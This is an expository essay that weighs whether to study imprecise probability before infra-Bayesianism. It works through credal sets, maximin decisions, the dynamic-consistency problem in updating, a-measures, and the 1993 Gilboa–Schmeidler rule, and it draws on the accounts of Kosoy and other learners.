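# Whether to study imprecise probability before infra-Bayesianism

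## The two theories and the question of which to learn first

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced it in 2020 in a series of online posts. It is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to prove statements about how an AI system will behave in an environment it does not yet know. Infra-Bayesianism builds on imprecise probability, an older theory that represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, or with lower and upper bounds, instead of a single distribution. Philosophers and statisticians have worked on imprecise probability in its modern form since the 1970s, and the field now has its own textbooks, conferences and schools.

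Anyone who wants to learn infra-Bayesianism therefore has to decide whether to study the older field first or start with the newer theory and pick up what it borrows along the way. Both routes take time. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa warned that the posts build new concepts on one another as a mathematics textbook does, and that nobody could read them in a single sitting. Imprecise probability has several decades of literature behind it. Infra-Bayesianism addresses a problem with ordinary Bayesian learning, and starting with that problem helps show what a newcomer would gain from the older literature.

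### Why a Bayesian learner needs the truth among its hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to a collection of hypotheses, and updates these probabilities as observations come in. The setting is realizable if one of the hypotheses is the true environment. Strong theorems hold in realizable settings, and Brittany Gelb, who wrote an introductory course on infra-Bayesianism, describes one in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. If the prior gives the true hypothesis any positive probability, the learner's predictions eventually come close to the real probabilities of events, as long as the learner keeps to the same policy. Models with a continuum of hypotheses require more conditions. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) gives a standard list, starting with the condition that the model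 contains the true distribution.

In a non-realizable setting, the learner's posterior can still be quite useful, though how useful varies a good deal from case to case. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) notes that, under suitable regularity conditions, a learner with a wrong model converges to the member of that model that fits the data best. Gelb gives the simple example of a learner that watches a coin and assumes independent tosses with an unknown bias, all biases being equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule. If the coin in fact alternates strictly between heads and tails, the learner never detects the pattern, but its estimate settles at one half, which is as good as its hypotheses allow.

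Now let the same coin give one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. At the end of every run of heads, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of exactly 2/3. At the end of the runs of tails, the estimate for heads falls to 0.4, then 0.35, then 0.34. It swings between about one third and two thirds for ever, and at the end of each run it favours the side that has just come up, when a longer run of the other side is about to begin.

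A wrong model can also make a learner very confident without good reason. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a learner that allows a coin only two possible biases, 0.2 and 0.8. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 4^10, or about a million to one. More than a third of all series of 100 fair tosses are at least that unbalanced in one direction or the other. More data does not always help. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* constructs a case in which the posterior never converges to the best available hypothesis, even though that hypothesis has substantial prior weight.

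So Bayesian learning doesn't always fail when the model is wrong, but the learner loses the general guarantee. Other guarantees exist, but they need other assumptions. In an interview with Filan (2021) for the podcast AXRP, Kosoy mentioned results for ergodic environments, roughly those that settle into a stable long-run pattern, but objected that the interesting parts of the real world have not settled.

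Kosoy argues that a better choice of hypotheses could not restore realizability for an agent inside the world it studies. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent as a whole. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex still, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe the world exactly. Kosoy adds that self-reference is also a problem, because an agent that had a perfect prediction of its own next action could read the prediction and do the opposite.

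A reader of Gelb's essay raised a good objection to this. Suppose a learner must find out which of two functions is labelling graphs. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by asking for the label of a single graph of n points with every pair connected, since the first function gives n and the second gives 1. The learner has then identified a process that it could not simulate. Someone replied under the essay that the example works but is contrived, because nobody could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it means that the case for non-realizability rests more on how big the world is than on any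 general rule that one cannot learn what one cannot simulate.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

Kosoy's remedy is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. One example is the hypothesis that every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0, which leaves the odd-numbered bits open. Kosoy represents it by the set of all distributions that assign probability 1 to all the even-numbered bits being 0, whatever probabilities they assign to the odd-numbered bits.

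Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the set, as a Bayesian would. But an average of distributions is itself a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. For example, an average that treats them as fair coin tosses implies that half of them will certainly be ones in the long run. The agent has no grounds for that certainty if the bits come from a process too complex for it to compute. Kosoy's hypothesis gives the odd bits no probabilities. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

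The set in this example is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every weighted average of any two distributions in it. When there are only two possible outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Kosoy illustrates this with an event whose probability is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.45.

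Suppose someone offers a bet that pays 10 if the event happens and loses 5 if it does not. If the probability of the event is p, the expected value of the bet is 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5. The lower expectation is the smallest value this takes over the whole credal set, and the upper expectation is the largest:

- at p = 0.3 the bet is worth −0.5, which is the lower expectation;
- at p = 0.45 it is worth 1.75, which is the upper expectation.

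Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose lower expectation is highest. Refusing the bet is worth 0 for certain, which is more than the bet's lower expectation, so a maximin agent refuses. It also refuses the other side of the bet, which loses 10 if the event happens and pays 5 if it does not, because the lower expectation there is −1.75. An agent with a single probability of 0.375, the middle of the interval, would value the original bet at 0.625 and take it. Any single probability other than exactly one third gives one side of the bet a positive expectation.

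Holding both sides of the bet yields exactly zero whatever happens, yet the two lower expectations add up to −2.25. Unlike ordinary expectations, lower expectations are not additive in general, so adding them is probably the first habit that a reader trained in ordinary probability has to give up.

With more than two outcomes, a credal set holds more information than a list of intervals. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, uses a football match as an example. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that satisfy these judgements form a triangle. Over this triangle, a bet that pays 1 for a win and costs 1 for a draw has a lower expectation of 0. If one keeps only the lowest and highest probability of each result, the lower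 expectation drops to −1/6, because the intervals alone don't guarantee that a win is at least as likely as a draw. Walley also calls the lower expectation a lower prevision, a term associated with interpreting it as the highest price an agent would pay for the bet.

Gelb's main example is meant to show why refusing both sides of a bet can be wise. A powerful predictor, Omega, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. A player who bets wins 1.1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answers do not influence the truth, values the bet at 0.05 and accepts. But Omega can pick a question that Bob will get wrong unless he is right about both, which has a one in four chance. If Omega does this, Bob's expectation is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1, or −0.475 a round. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian player, has a credal set that covers every way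 in which Omega's choice might depend on the answers. The worst case for betting is negative, so she stays out and loses nothing. Gelb notes that Bob could also avoid the loss by adopting an odd belief about what causes what. And if Omega picked questions at random, Ingrid would give up an expected 0.05 a round by not betting.

### What existed before 2020, and what Appel and Kosoy added

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* traces the idea that belief need not be one exact number back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. From 1974, the philosopher Isaac Levi developed the version that uses convex sets, and he coined the term "credal set". Levi held that declining to name a probability can be the right response to thin evidence and need not reflect confusion about one's own opinions. He wanted convex sets because he saw the averages of two conflicting opinions as possible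 ways to resolve the conflict. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined the mathematical strands into a theory of statistics and did much to make "imprecise probability" the usual name. The field's society, SIPTA, dates from 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), researchers in economics, engineering and computer science also use these models.

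Appel and Kosoy took the credal set from this field and made it the unit of learning. In their theory each hypothesis is a set, and the agent has a prior over the sets. To value a policy π, the agent finds the worst-case expected utility within each set and then averages the results using the prior weights:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i \min_{P\in C_i} E_P[U\mid \pi]$$

Here C_i is the i-th hypothesis, w_i its prior weight and U the utility. Suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of an event between 0.3 and 0.45, another puts it between 0.6 and 0.8, and each has weight one half. A ticket that pays 100 if the event happens has a lower expectation of 30 under the first hypothesis and 60 under the second, so the agent values it at 45. As Kosoy explained to Filan, one can also merge the hypotheses into a single credal set first. The merged interval runs from 0.45 to 0.625, which again gives a value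 of 45. If the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent can learn this and use it. The truth therefore still has to lie within at least one hypothesis, but each hypothesis can be a very broad set.

Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism's main novelty as the connection between imprecise probability and reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. The theory also includes new mathematics. Its general object is the infradistribution, and a credal set is the special case that Kosoy and Appel call crisp. The main purpose of the extra generality is to let an agent update on evidence without abandoning its earlier plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Levi and Walley with the foundations and adds that infra-Bayesianism is more than an application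 of credal sets.

### Three answers, and three meanings of "learning" the theory

The obvious advice is to learn imprecise probability first, because it makes infra-Bayesianism quicker to pick up. The two theories start from the same object, so someone who has spent a month computing lower expectations will recognise a crisp infradistribution immediately. If this is right, people who come from imprecise probability should report that they had little trouble with the early definitions and began to struggle only when they reached the new material.

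But the older field could also mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard assumption is that an agent who learns something new updates each distribution in its set separately. Kosoy calls this the naive method, because after such an update a maximin agent may depart from the plan it made beforehand. A reader who applies the standard rule out of habit would have to unlearn that habit. If this is a real problem, well-prepared readers should make specific mistakes that can be traced to a convention of the older field.

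Studying imprecise probability first might instead take more time than it saves. Walley arranges eight kinds of model by generality, and the basic form of infra-Bayesianism needs only two of them, sets of distributions and the corresponding lower expectations. Much of the philosophy is also unnecessary. Levi's case for convexity is contested, for example, but the dispute makes no difference to a maximin agent. The expected value of an average of two distributions lies between their own expected values, so adding the averages to a set never changes its minimum expected value. On this view, readers who skip the older field should get about as far as those who don't, as long as their course explains credal sets when it reaches them.

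The right answer may depend on what the newcomer wants to be able to do. Grasping the idea means understanding why a hypothesis might be a set, and being able to work through a bet like the one above. Following the proofs requires convex and functional analysis, because the original posts use convex cones in infinite-dimensional spaces and a duality between sets of measures and the functions that give their lower expectations. A mathematician who has never heard of Walley may know this material, and a philosopher who knows Levi's work well may not. Producing new results takes different knowledge. In 2021 Kosoy wanted above all to prove bounds on regret, the shortfall between what a learner earns and some benchmark, and a person who hopes to do that needs the theory of reinforcement learning. Imprecise probability quite possibly helps a great deal with the idea, somewhat with the proofs and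 hardly at all with the regret bounds, so a reader's report that "it helped" means little unless one knows which of these the reader was attempting.

### What evidence there is

The evidence on which theory to learn first consists of testimony, teaching material and research papers. There appears to be no survey of people who have learned infra-Bayesianism, and no controlled comparison of similar readers who took the two routes.

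The testimony comes from a handful of people, including Kosoy, who have described what they knew when they started or where they got stuck. It is the most direct evidence but also the most selective, because people who gave up rarely publish their reasons.

Teaching material shows what experienced people think a beginner needs. Appel and Kosoy now recommend Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction instead of their own posts, and it covers reinforcement learning before credal sets. In imprecise probability, Quaeghebeur's (2026) timetable for *Imprecise probability foundations*, a day of teaching at the SIPTA school in Munich, gives credal sets 50 minutes between 9:00 and 17:30. These are teachers' judgements, and nobody seems to have tested them against a different order.

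The papers show which parts of the older field researchers use. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), for instance, studies repeated choice among options whose payoffs are partly subject to Knightian uncertainty, and it covers Levi and Walley in a few sentences. Its argument therefore probably needs little more from them, but this brief coverage is weak evidence of what the researchers had read beforehand or whether that reading saved them time.

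## Vanessa Kosoy, who began with little imprecise probability

Kosoy, who came up with most of the ideas in infra-Bayesianism, told Filan on AXRP in March 2021 that she had not read much about imprecise probability when she started. "I probably just heard the general idea vaguely," she said. By then she had more than fifteen years of experience in software engineering and about five in AI alignment research.

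Kosoy is recalling this from memory, qualifies it with "probably", and is not a typical newcomer. Her success gives little evidence about whether a beginner can follow the theory without the older field, since someone who can invent the proofs can surely read them. But comparing what she and Appel had to work out for themselves with what was already in print helps estimate how much work earlier reading would have saved them. The best example is the rule for updating on evidence, where they got stuck. Kosoy later named a 1993 economics paper that contains an equivalent rule.

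### From incomplete models to infra-Bayesianism

An early version of the idea, in Kosoy's (2017) *Forecasting using incomplete models*, concerns only prediction. A forecaster watches an endless sequence of observations and at each step gives a probability distribution over everything still to come. Its hypotheses are "incomplete models", convex sets of probability measures on sequences, which are credal sets under another name. Kosoy described them as a hybrid of probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty. One example describes a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. Another describes a noisy sensor with three possible readings, which gives a purely random reading three times in ten. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever process lies behind the sensor, and the incomplete model contains every process that meets this condition at each step.

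In the main theorem, Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that the true process satisfies. If every second bit repeats the one before, the forecaster eventually gives that pattern a probability close to one, even if it never learns to predict the other bits. The convergence is fairly weak, because two forecasts count as close if no sufficiently smooth bet has very different expected values under them.

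Kosoy's proof adapts a device from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The forecasts act as prices in a betting market, and each incomplete model has its own gamblers. They look for bets that must be profitable if the true process satisfies the model and the current prices do not. A fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model, that model's gamblers would win without limit, so the forecasts cannot keep straying.

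The paper has nine references, mostly to learning theory, probability and fixed-point theorems, and none to Walley, Levi or the economists who studied maximin with sets of priors. The closest to imprecise probability is a paper on "defensive forecasting" that Glenn Shafer co-wrote. The list fits Kosoy's later account well, though Kosoy may have read work that the paper doesn't cite.

Kosoy nevertheless arrived at the older field's standard way of updating. When there are finitely many possible observation histories y, the updated version of a model M is

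$$M(y)=\overline{\{\mu(\cdot\mid y):\ \mu\in M,\ \mu(y)>0\}}$$

In words, one conditions each measure in the set separately, leaves out any that gave the history probability zero, and adds the boundary. She called this method naive four years later. It causes no trouble in the 2017 paper because the forecaster only has to determine which futures its hypotheses still allow and never has to choose an action.

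Appel and Kosoy ran into difficulty when they turned to agents that act. Appel had planned a short write-up of Kosoy's scattered posts about incomplete models. By their account, the mathematical details did not work out, then Kosoy found a more general structure that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the project grew for five months. Its first post is dated 26 August 2020 on the topic page *Infra-Bayesianism*. For an agent that acts, a hypothesis has to be a set of environments, each of which responds to what the agent does, and the agent picks its policy by maximin. Kosoy and Appel already had a suitable space of environments from an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning With Imperceptible Rewards*, but they "could find no good update rule for a set of environments".

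### Where updating each distribution goes wrong

They wanted an update rule with dynamic consistency. This means that if two policies differ only in what the agent does after some observation, and the first looks better once the agent updates on that observation, then the first must also have looked better at the start.

Diffractor and Vanessa use a small example to show how conditioning each distribution separately breaks this requirement. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 regardless of what it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

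There are four policies. Their expected rewards are:

| Says on heads | Says on tails | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

A maximin agent therefore plans to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin lands heads, conditioning rules out neither environment, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0 either way. Before the flip, saying "tails" on heads was worth 0.5 and saying "heads" was worth 0.25, but after the update the agent has no preference between them.

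Walley's generalized Bayes rule gives the same answer. It defines the value of an option given heads as the number v that makes the lower expectation of a certain bet zero. The bet gives the option's reward minus v if the coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. For saying "heads", the bet is worth 0.5(1 − v) in COPY and 0.5(0 − v) in REVERSE HEADS. The smaller of these is zero when v = 0. For saying "tails", the two values are swapped, so v is again 0. When every distribution in the set gives the observation a probability above some fixed positive number, the generalized Bayes rule amounts to conditioning each distribution separately.

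Kosoy explained on AXRP that a maximin plan hedges across branches. Saying "tails" on heads earns nothing in COPY, but the agent can accept this because in COPY it earns 1 when the coin lands tails. In REVERSE HEADS it earns only 0.5 on tails, so it has a greater need for a good result on heads. If the agent conditions on heads, it ignores the tails branch and no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

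A small change turns the tie into a preference for the wrong answer. A reader of the post suggested that saying "heads" after the coin lands heads should give 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. The best plan is still to always say "tails", which has a worst case of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for matching the coin. But after seeing heads, an agent that conditions each environment separately finds that "heads" guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees 0. It therefore says "heads", and its overall guarantee drops from 0.5 to 0.3.

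Randomizing doesn't help either. Appel and Kosoy consider only deterministic policies, partly because they don't want to assume that an agent has a source of random numbers that its environment cannot read or tamper with. If the agent in the original example has such a source, its best plan is to say "tails" on heads three-quarters of the time, which guarantees 0.625. But once it has seen heads and conditioned each environment separately, it prefers to say "tails" half the time. Following this preference guarantees it only 0.5.

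The reader used the changed example to object that once the coin shows heads, a choice that guarantees 0.1 looks better than one that guarantees nothing, and asked why the agent should defer to its earlier self. The theory's developers replied that one can ask the same about Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective too. Their case for consistency was mostly practical. A regret bound measures an agent's performance from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm designed to meet such a bound should keep to that standpoint. They also granted that an earlier self sometimes has reason to trust a later self's reasoning more than its own. Dynamic consistency is therefore a requirement that suits this research programme, and someone who rejects it has much less use for a new update rule.

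### A-measures

Appel and Kosoy's solution keeps two pieces of information that ordinary conditioning discards. The first is how much probability each distribution gave to what happened. Suppose one distribution in the set gave an observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Conditioning each separately keeps both in the set but discards the fact that the first made the observation fifty times as likely. Appel and Kosoy therefore begin by restricting each distribution to the observed branch without scaling it back up to one, so the first has a total weight of 0.5 and the second has 0.01.

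In the coin example this is not enough, because both environments gave heads the same probability. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the two choices still tie with a worst case of 0. The agent also has to remember what its plan would have earned in the branch that did not happen. An a-measure pairs a scaled distribution with a constant that records this value.

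Given that the agent would have said "tails" on tails, the constant for COPY is half of 1, or 0.5, and the constant for REVERSE HEADS is half of 0.5, or 0.25. The scale is 0.5 in both. If an option earns x in COPY and y in REVERSE HEADS now that the coin has landed heads, its worst-case value is

$$\min(0.5x+0.5,\ \ 0.5y+0.25)$$

- For saying "heads", x = 1 and y = 0, which gives min(1, 0.25) = 0.25.
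- For saying "tails", x = 0 and y = 1, which gives min(0.5, 0.75) = 0.5.

These are the values in the original plan, so the agent still prefers "tails". The same calculation works after a bad plan. If the agent would have said "heads" on tails, the constants are 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.25 and "tails" 0, so the agent should say "heads", as the table also implies. So what the agent should do after heads depends on what it would have done after tails. An ordinary Bayesian can ignore this, because with a single distribution the constant is the same for every option and cancels out.

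The general recipe is short. Let C be the original set of distributions, E the event observed, f the reward that an option brings if E happens, and h the reward that the plan would have brought otherwise. The updated value of the option is

$$\min_{P\in C}\Big(P(E)\,E_P[f\mid E]\;+\;P(\text{not }E)\,E_P[h\mid \text{not }E]\Big)$$

The factor P(E) is the scale and the second term is the constant. When the next observation arrives, the agent cuts the remaining measures down again and adds the value of the newly excluded branch to each constant.

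One step remains, which is to put the values back on a normal scale. In the coin example, an option that pays 0 in both environments currently has a value of 0.25, and one that pays 1 in both has a value of 0.75. To turn these into 0 and 1, subtract 0.25 and divide by 0.5:

$$\frac{\min(0.5x+0.5,\ 0.5y+0.25)-0.25}{0.5}=\min(x+0.5,\ y)$$

Saying "heads" is now worth 0 and saying "tails" is worth 0.5. The extra 0.5 is added to the agent's value under COPY, the environment in which its plan would have done better on the other branch.

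This function does not behave as a lower prevision should. Saying "tails" has payoffs (0, 1) and a value of 0.5. Halving the payoffs to (0, 0.5) gives a value of min(0.5, 0.5), which is still 0.5. With a credal set, halving every payoff halves every expected value, including the smallest. The lower expectation of a package of bets over a credal set is also at least the sum of the bets' separate lower expectations. Under this function, two tickets that each pay (0, 0.5) are worth 0.5 each, but together they pay (0, 1) and are worth only 0.5.

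The agent began with a credal set, but after one observation no credal set can represent its values, which is why Appel and Kosoy needed infradistributions that are not crisp. Kosoy told AXRP that she finds it more elegant to define an infradistribution by the values it assigns rather than by a-measures. These values must not fall when payoffs rise, and the value of an average of two options must be at least the average of their values. The function min(x + 0.5, y) meets both conditions. A reader who has learned from Walley that values scale with the stakes would probably suspect an arithmetical error here, but one new to lower previsions would have no such expectation to give up.

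### The rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published

In 2022 someone wrote in an online discussion that imprecise Bayesians had not found a good update rule, and that infra-Bayesianism generalized their theory partly to solve this. Kosoy agreed that conditioning every distribution is dynamically inconsistent, but replied that the right rule already appears in a 1993 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. They treated beliefs as orderings of possible actions instead of using a-measures or nonlinear functionals, but the result is equivalent.

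Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, took up a difficulty that comes with giving up a single prior. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, explains both the difficulty and their answer. Suppose an agent wants to compare two options, f and g, on the assumption that an event E has happened. A natural method is to use its preferences before the event to compare two packages. The first gives f if E happens, the second gives g if E happens, and both give the same third option h if it doesn't. The agent then prefers f to g given E if it prefers the first package to the second.

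For an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, h doesn't matter, because it adds the same amount to both packages. This is the sure-thing principle. A maximin agent with a set of priors violates it, because h can change which prior is the worst case. The agent's preference between f and g given E then depends on h, so one has to choose h before defining an update rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler define a family of rules, one for each h.

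In infra-Bayesianism, the general recipe for a-measures gives the lower expectation of the package "f if E, h otherwise". If h is what the agent's own plan would have earned, comparing a-measures gives the same ranking as comparing packages, and normalizing the values does not change it. The agent is therefore dynamically consistent, because it still compares complete plans by its original standard.

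However, according to Pires, Gilboa and Schmeidler argued for making h the best possible prize instead. The agent then reasons as if everything would have gone perfectly had E not happened, which they thought suited the pessimism of someone averse to uncertainty. This choice corresponds to a maximum likelihood rule, in which the agent keeps only the priors that gave E the highest probability and conditions those on E. In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the agent would discard the second distribution. If both a set of priors and a non-additive probability can describe the decision maker, the rule is also the Dempster–Shafer rule from the theory of belief functions.

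In the coin example, the best-prize rule does no better than conditioning each environment. Both environments gave heads a probability of one half, so maximum likelihood keeps both. If the tails branch yields 1 in either environment, saying "heads" and saying "tails" are each worth 0.5 in the worst case, and the agent is indifferent again.

Pires instead defended the rule that updates every prior, and justified it with a condition on preferences. Suppose that, given E, the agent is indifferent between an option and a guaranteed reward. Then beforehand it should be indifferent between the guaranteed reward and a package that gives the option if E happens and the reward otherwise. When every prior gives E a positive probability, an agent whose preferences otherwise fit the maximin model meets this condition only if it updates every prior by Bayes' rule. Pires admitted that the rule might look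 extreme, because it keeps priors that gave what happened a very small probability, but argued that a cautious agent should not drop a prior until it is sure that the prior is false.

The three approaches thus differ in what they put in the branch that did not happen. The reader's version of the coin example, in which "heads" on heads pays 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS, separates them from the original plan most clearly:

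| Rule | Reward assumed on tails | "Heads" | "Tails" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update every prior | the option's own updated value | 0.1 | 0 | "heads" |
| Best prize | 1 in both environments | 0.55 | 0.5 | "heads" |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1 in COPY, 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, as planned | 0.3 | 0.5 | "tails" |

Only the last agrees with the plan. Kosoy is therefore right that the 1993 paper already contained the correct rule, in the sense that its family of rules includes it. But someone who learned only the version its authors recommended would have had the wrong rule for Kosoy's purpose.

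As in the interview, she said the main novelty was the link to reinforcement learning and not the update rule, although she thought that her and Appel's formulation of the rule had some advantages. She also counted as new the consequences for decision problems in which a predictor anticipates the agent's choice, and a later extension of the theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. She did not spell out the advantages of the formulation in her comment. One is probably that a set of a-measures works as a complete state of belief, so the agent can keep updating it without going back to the full list of plans it might once have followed.

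### How much earlier reading would have saved

The case for reading first is that the answer had been in print for 27 years when the sequence appeared. Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper was published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, and EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 255 citations for it. Even without the exact rule, Appel and Kosoy would have learned from the surrounding literature what to expect. Pires states that without a single prior, there is no single answer to how to update, and gives the failure of the sure-thing principle as the reason. A researcher who knew this in 2017 would have expected trouble as soon as the forecaster became an agent.

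But an ordinary course in imprecise probability probably would not have led Kosoy there. The literature on maximin preferences belongs to economic decision theory and uses different vocabulary. Pires calls Kosoy's "naive" method full Bayesian updating, and Wang calls it the generalized Bayes rule in *Conditional preferences and updating* (2003). The abstract of Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1991 discussion paper, which preceded the published version, mentions non-additive probabilities, maximum likelihood and the foundations of classical statistics, but not dynamic consistency. A reader could recognize the paper as the solution only if they already knew that the agent's own plan belonged in the place of h, and by then they would have solved most of the problem.

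If Kosoy had taken a course that taught the generalized Bayes rule, she would have learned a name for something she had already worked out, and a respectable defence of it. That might have helped her see the problem sooner, or it might have persuaded her that the rule was sound and the demand for dynamic consistency misguided, which is a reasonable position. Her account doesn't show which is more likely.

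Finding the 1993 paper on the first day would have saved Appel and Kosoy only some of the five months they spent on their joint work, and perhaps some of the time behind Kosoy's earlier posts. Besides the update rule, the joint work included a duality theorem, the treatment of predictors and the first results on learning. They would still have had to build the mathematics that connects the rule to learning.

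Kosoy has since questioned how much the update rule mattered. When the person she corrected in 2022 suggested that the theory's guarantees had needed a good update rule, she replied that she was not sure. She had already pointed out to AXRP that an agent does not need to update if it chooses its whole policy in advance and follows it. She now thought good learning algorithms were more important in practice. Her first results on them, for simple repeated choices, suggested a narrower kind of hypothesis than credal sets, whereas the update rule had required a broader kind. If that continues to hold, the 1993 paper would have saved her time on a part of the theory that matters less to learning than it seemed to in 2020.

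## Readers who came from ordinary probability

Most people who have described learning infra-Bayesianism already knew ordinary probability when they started, and none of those discussed here reports having studied imprecise probability first. They include a podcast host, the writer of an alignment research newsletter, a mathematician who spent three months on the theory, and people who left questions under the posts. Some were missing a concept, some lacked the mathematical background, and some could not follow the notation. A course in imprecise probability would have helped much more with some of these difficulties than with others.

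### Why not average over the set?

Filan had read the posts before interviewing Kosoy for AXRP, but still could not see how a convex set of distributions helps with a world outside the agent's hypotheses. Filan pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian could spread a prior over the whole set, and would then do well in worlds inside the set and badly in worlds outside it. Another reader, who wrote an introduction using pictures and school mathematics, similarly wondered why the agent could not always pick an uninformative prior.

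Kosoy answered with the example of a sequence in which every even bit is 0 and the odd bits may be anything. (The transcript of her answer swaps odd and even partway through, which makes it harder to follow.) Averaging leaves the agent with groundless predictions about the odd bits, but these do no harm until something depends on them, so it helps to add a bet to the example.

Suppose that before each odd-numbered bit, the agent can either guess it, winning 1 if right and nothing if wrong, or take a guaranteed 0.4. A Bayesian that has averaged over the set gives the next bit some probability p of being 1. Guessing the likelier value has an expected payoff equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is at least 0.5. So the Bayesian always guesses, whatever its prior and observations.

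Now suppose that this Bayesian is a deterministic program. The odd bits could come from a process that runs the same program to compute the Bayesian's next guess, then outputs the opposite value. This process fits the hypothesis, since the odd bits may be anything. For a maximin agent, each guess has a lower expectation of 0, because the credal set includes distributions under which the guess is certainly wrong, so the agent takes the 0.4 every time. After 100 odd bits, it has 40 and the Bayesian has 0.

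A Bayesian that learns from its mistakes can still get every odd bit wrong if the process generating those bits reverses its guesses. For example, a learner might apply Laplace's rule to the odd bits and guess 1 when the two values are equally likely. It first guesses 1, and the bit is 0. Its probability for 1 drops to 1/3, so it guesses 0, and the bit is 1. Its probability for 1 then returns to 1/2 and the cycle repeats, so the odd bits alternate. A learner with a wider prior would notice the alternation, but a process that reversed that learner's guesses would produce a more complicated sequence. The process must do all the learner's computing, so it is always too complex to be one of the learner's hypotheses.

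Kosoy described this as a Bayesian agent's dogmatic belief that the world has limited complexity, and noted that even Bayesians expect trouble from giving probability one to something false. An uninformative prior doesn't avoid the problem, since it also has to give one of the two values a probability of at least one half. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* points out that an agent cannot treat all environments as equally possible, or even include them all in its prior, because of the "no-free-lunch" theorems of learning theory.

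The example depends on the certain payment being less than 0.5. If it were 0.6, the Bayesian would guess only when at least 60% confident. Suppose its prior gives a weight of one half to the hypothesis that the odd bits are fair coin tosses, and the process always outputs whichever value the Bayesian thinks less likely. Each time the Bayesian is at least 60% confident and wrong, the weight of the coin-toss hypothesis grows by a factor of at least 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The weight never shrinks on the other odd bits. Since the weight starts at one half and cannot exceed one, the Bayesian can make at most three such mistakes, and after that it takes the 0.6. So a Bayesian can learn to be cautious, at least against this process. But it can never value both guesses at less than one half, because its probabilities for 0 and 1 must add up to one, whereas the lower expectations here are both 0.

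The result would also change if the agent could toss a private coin. Guessing by coin toss gives an expected 0.5 on each odd bit, however the bits arise, so a maximin agent would guess this way and decline the 0.4. Appel and Kosoy's agents can't do this because their policies are deterministic.

Caution reduces the maximin agent's reward when the odd bits are easy to predict. If they are all 1, the Bayesian soon earns 1 each time, while the maximin agent keeps taking 0.4. Filan then asked about hypotheses for other patterns, such as the binary digits of pi, which led to the remedy of giving the agent a prior over many credal sets.

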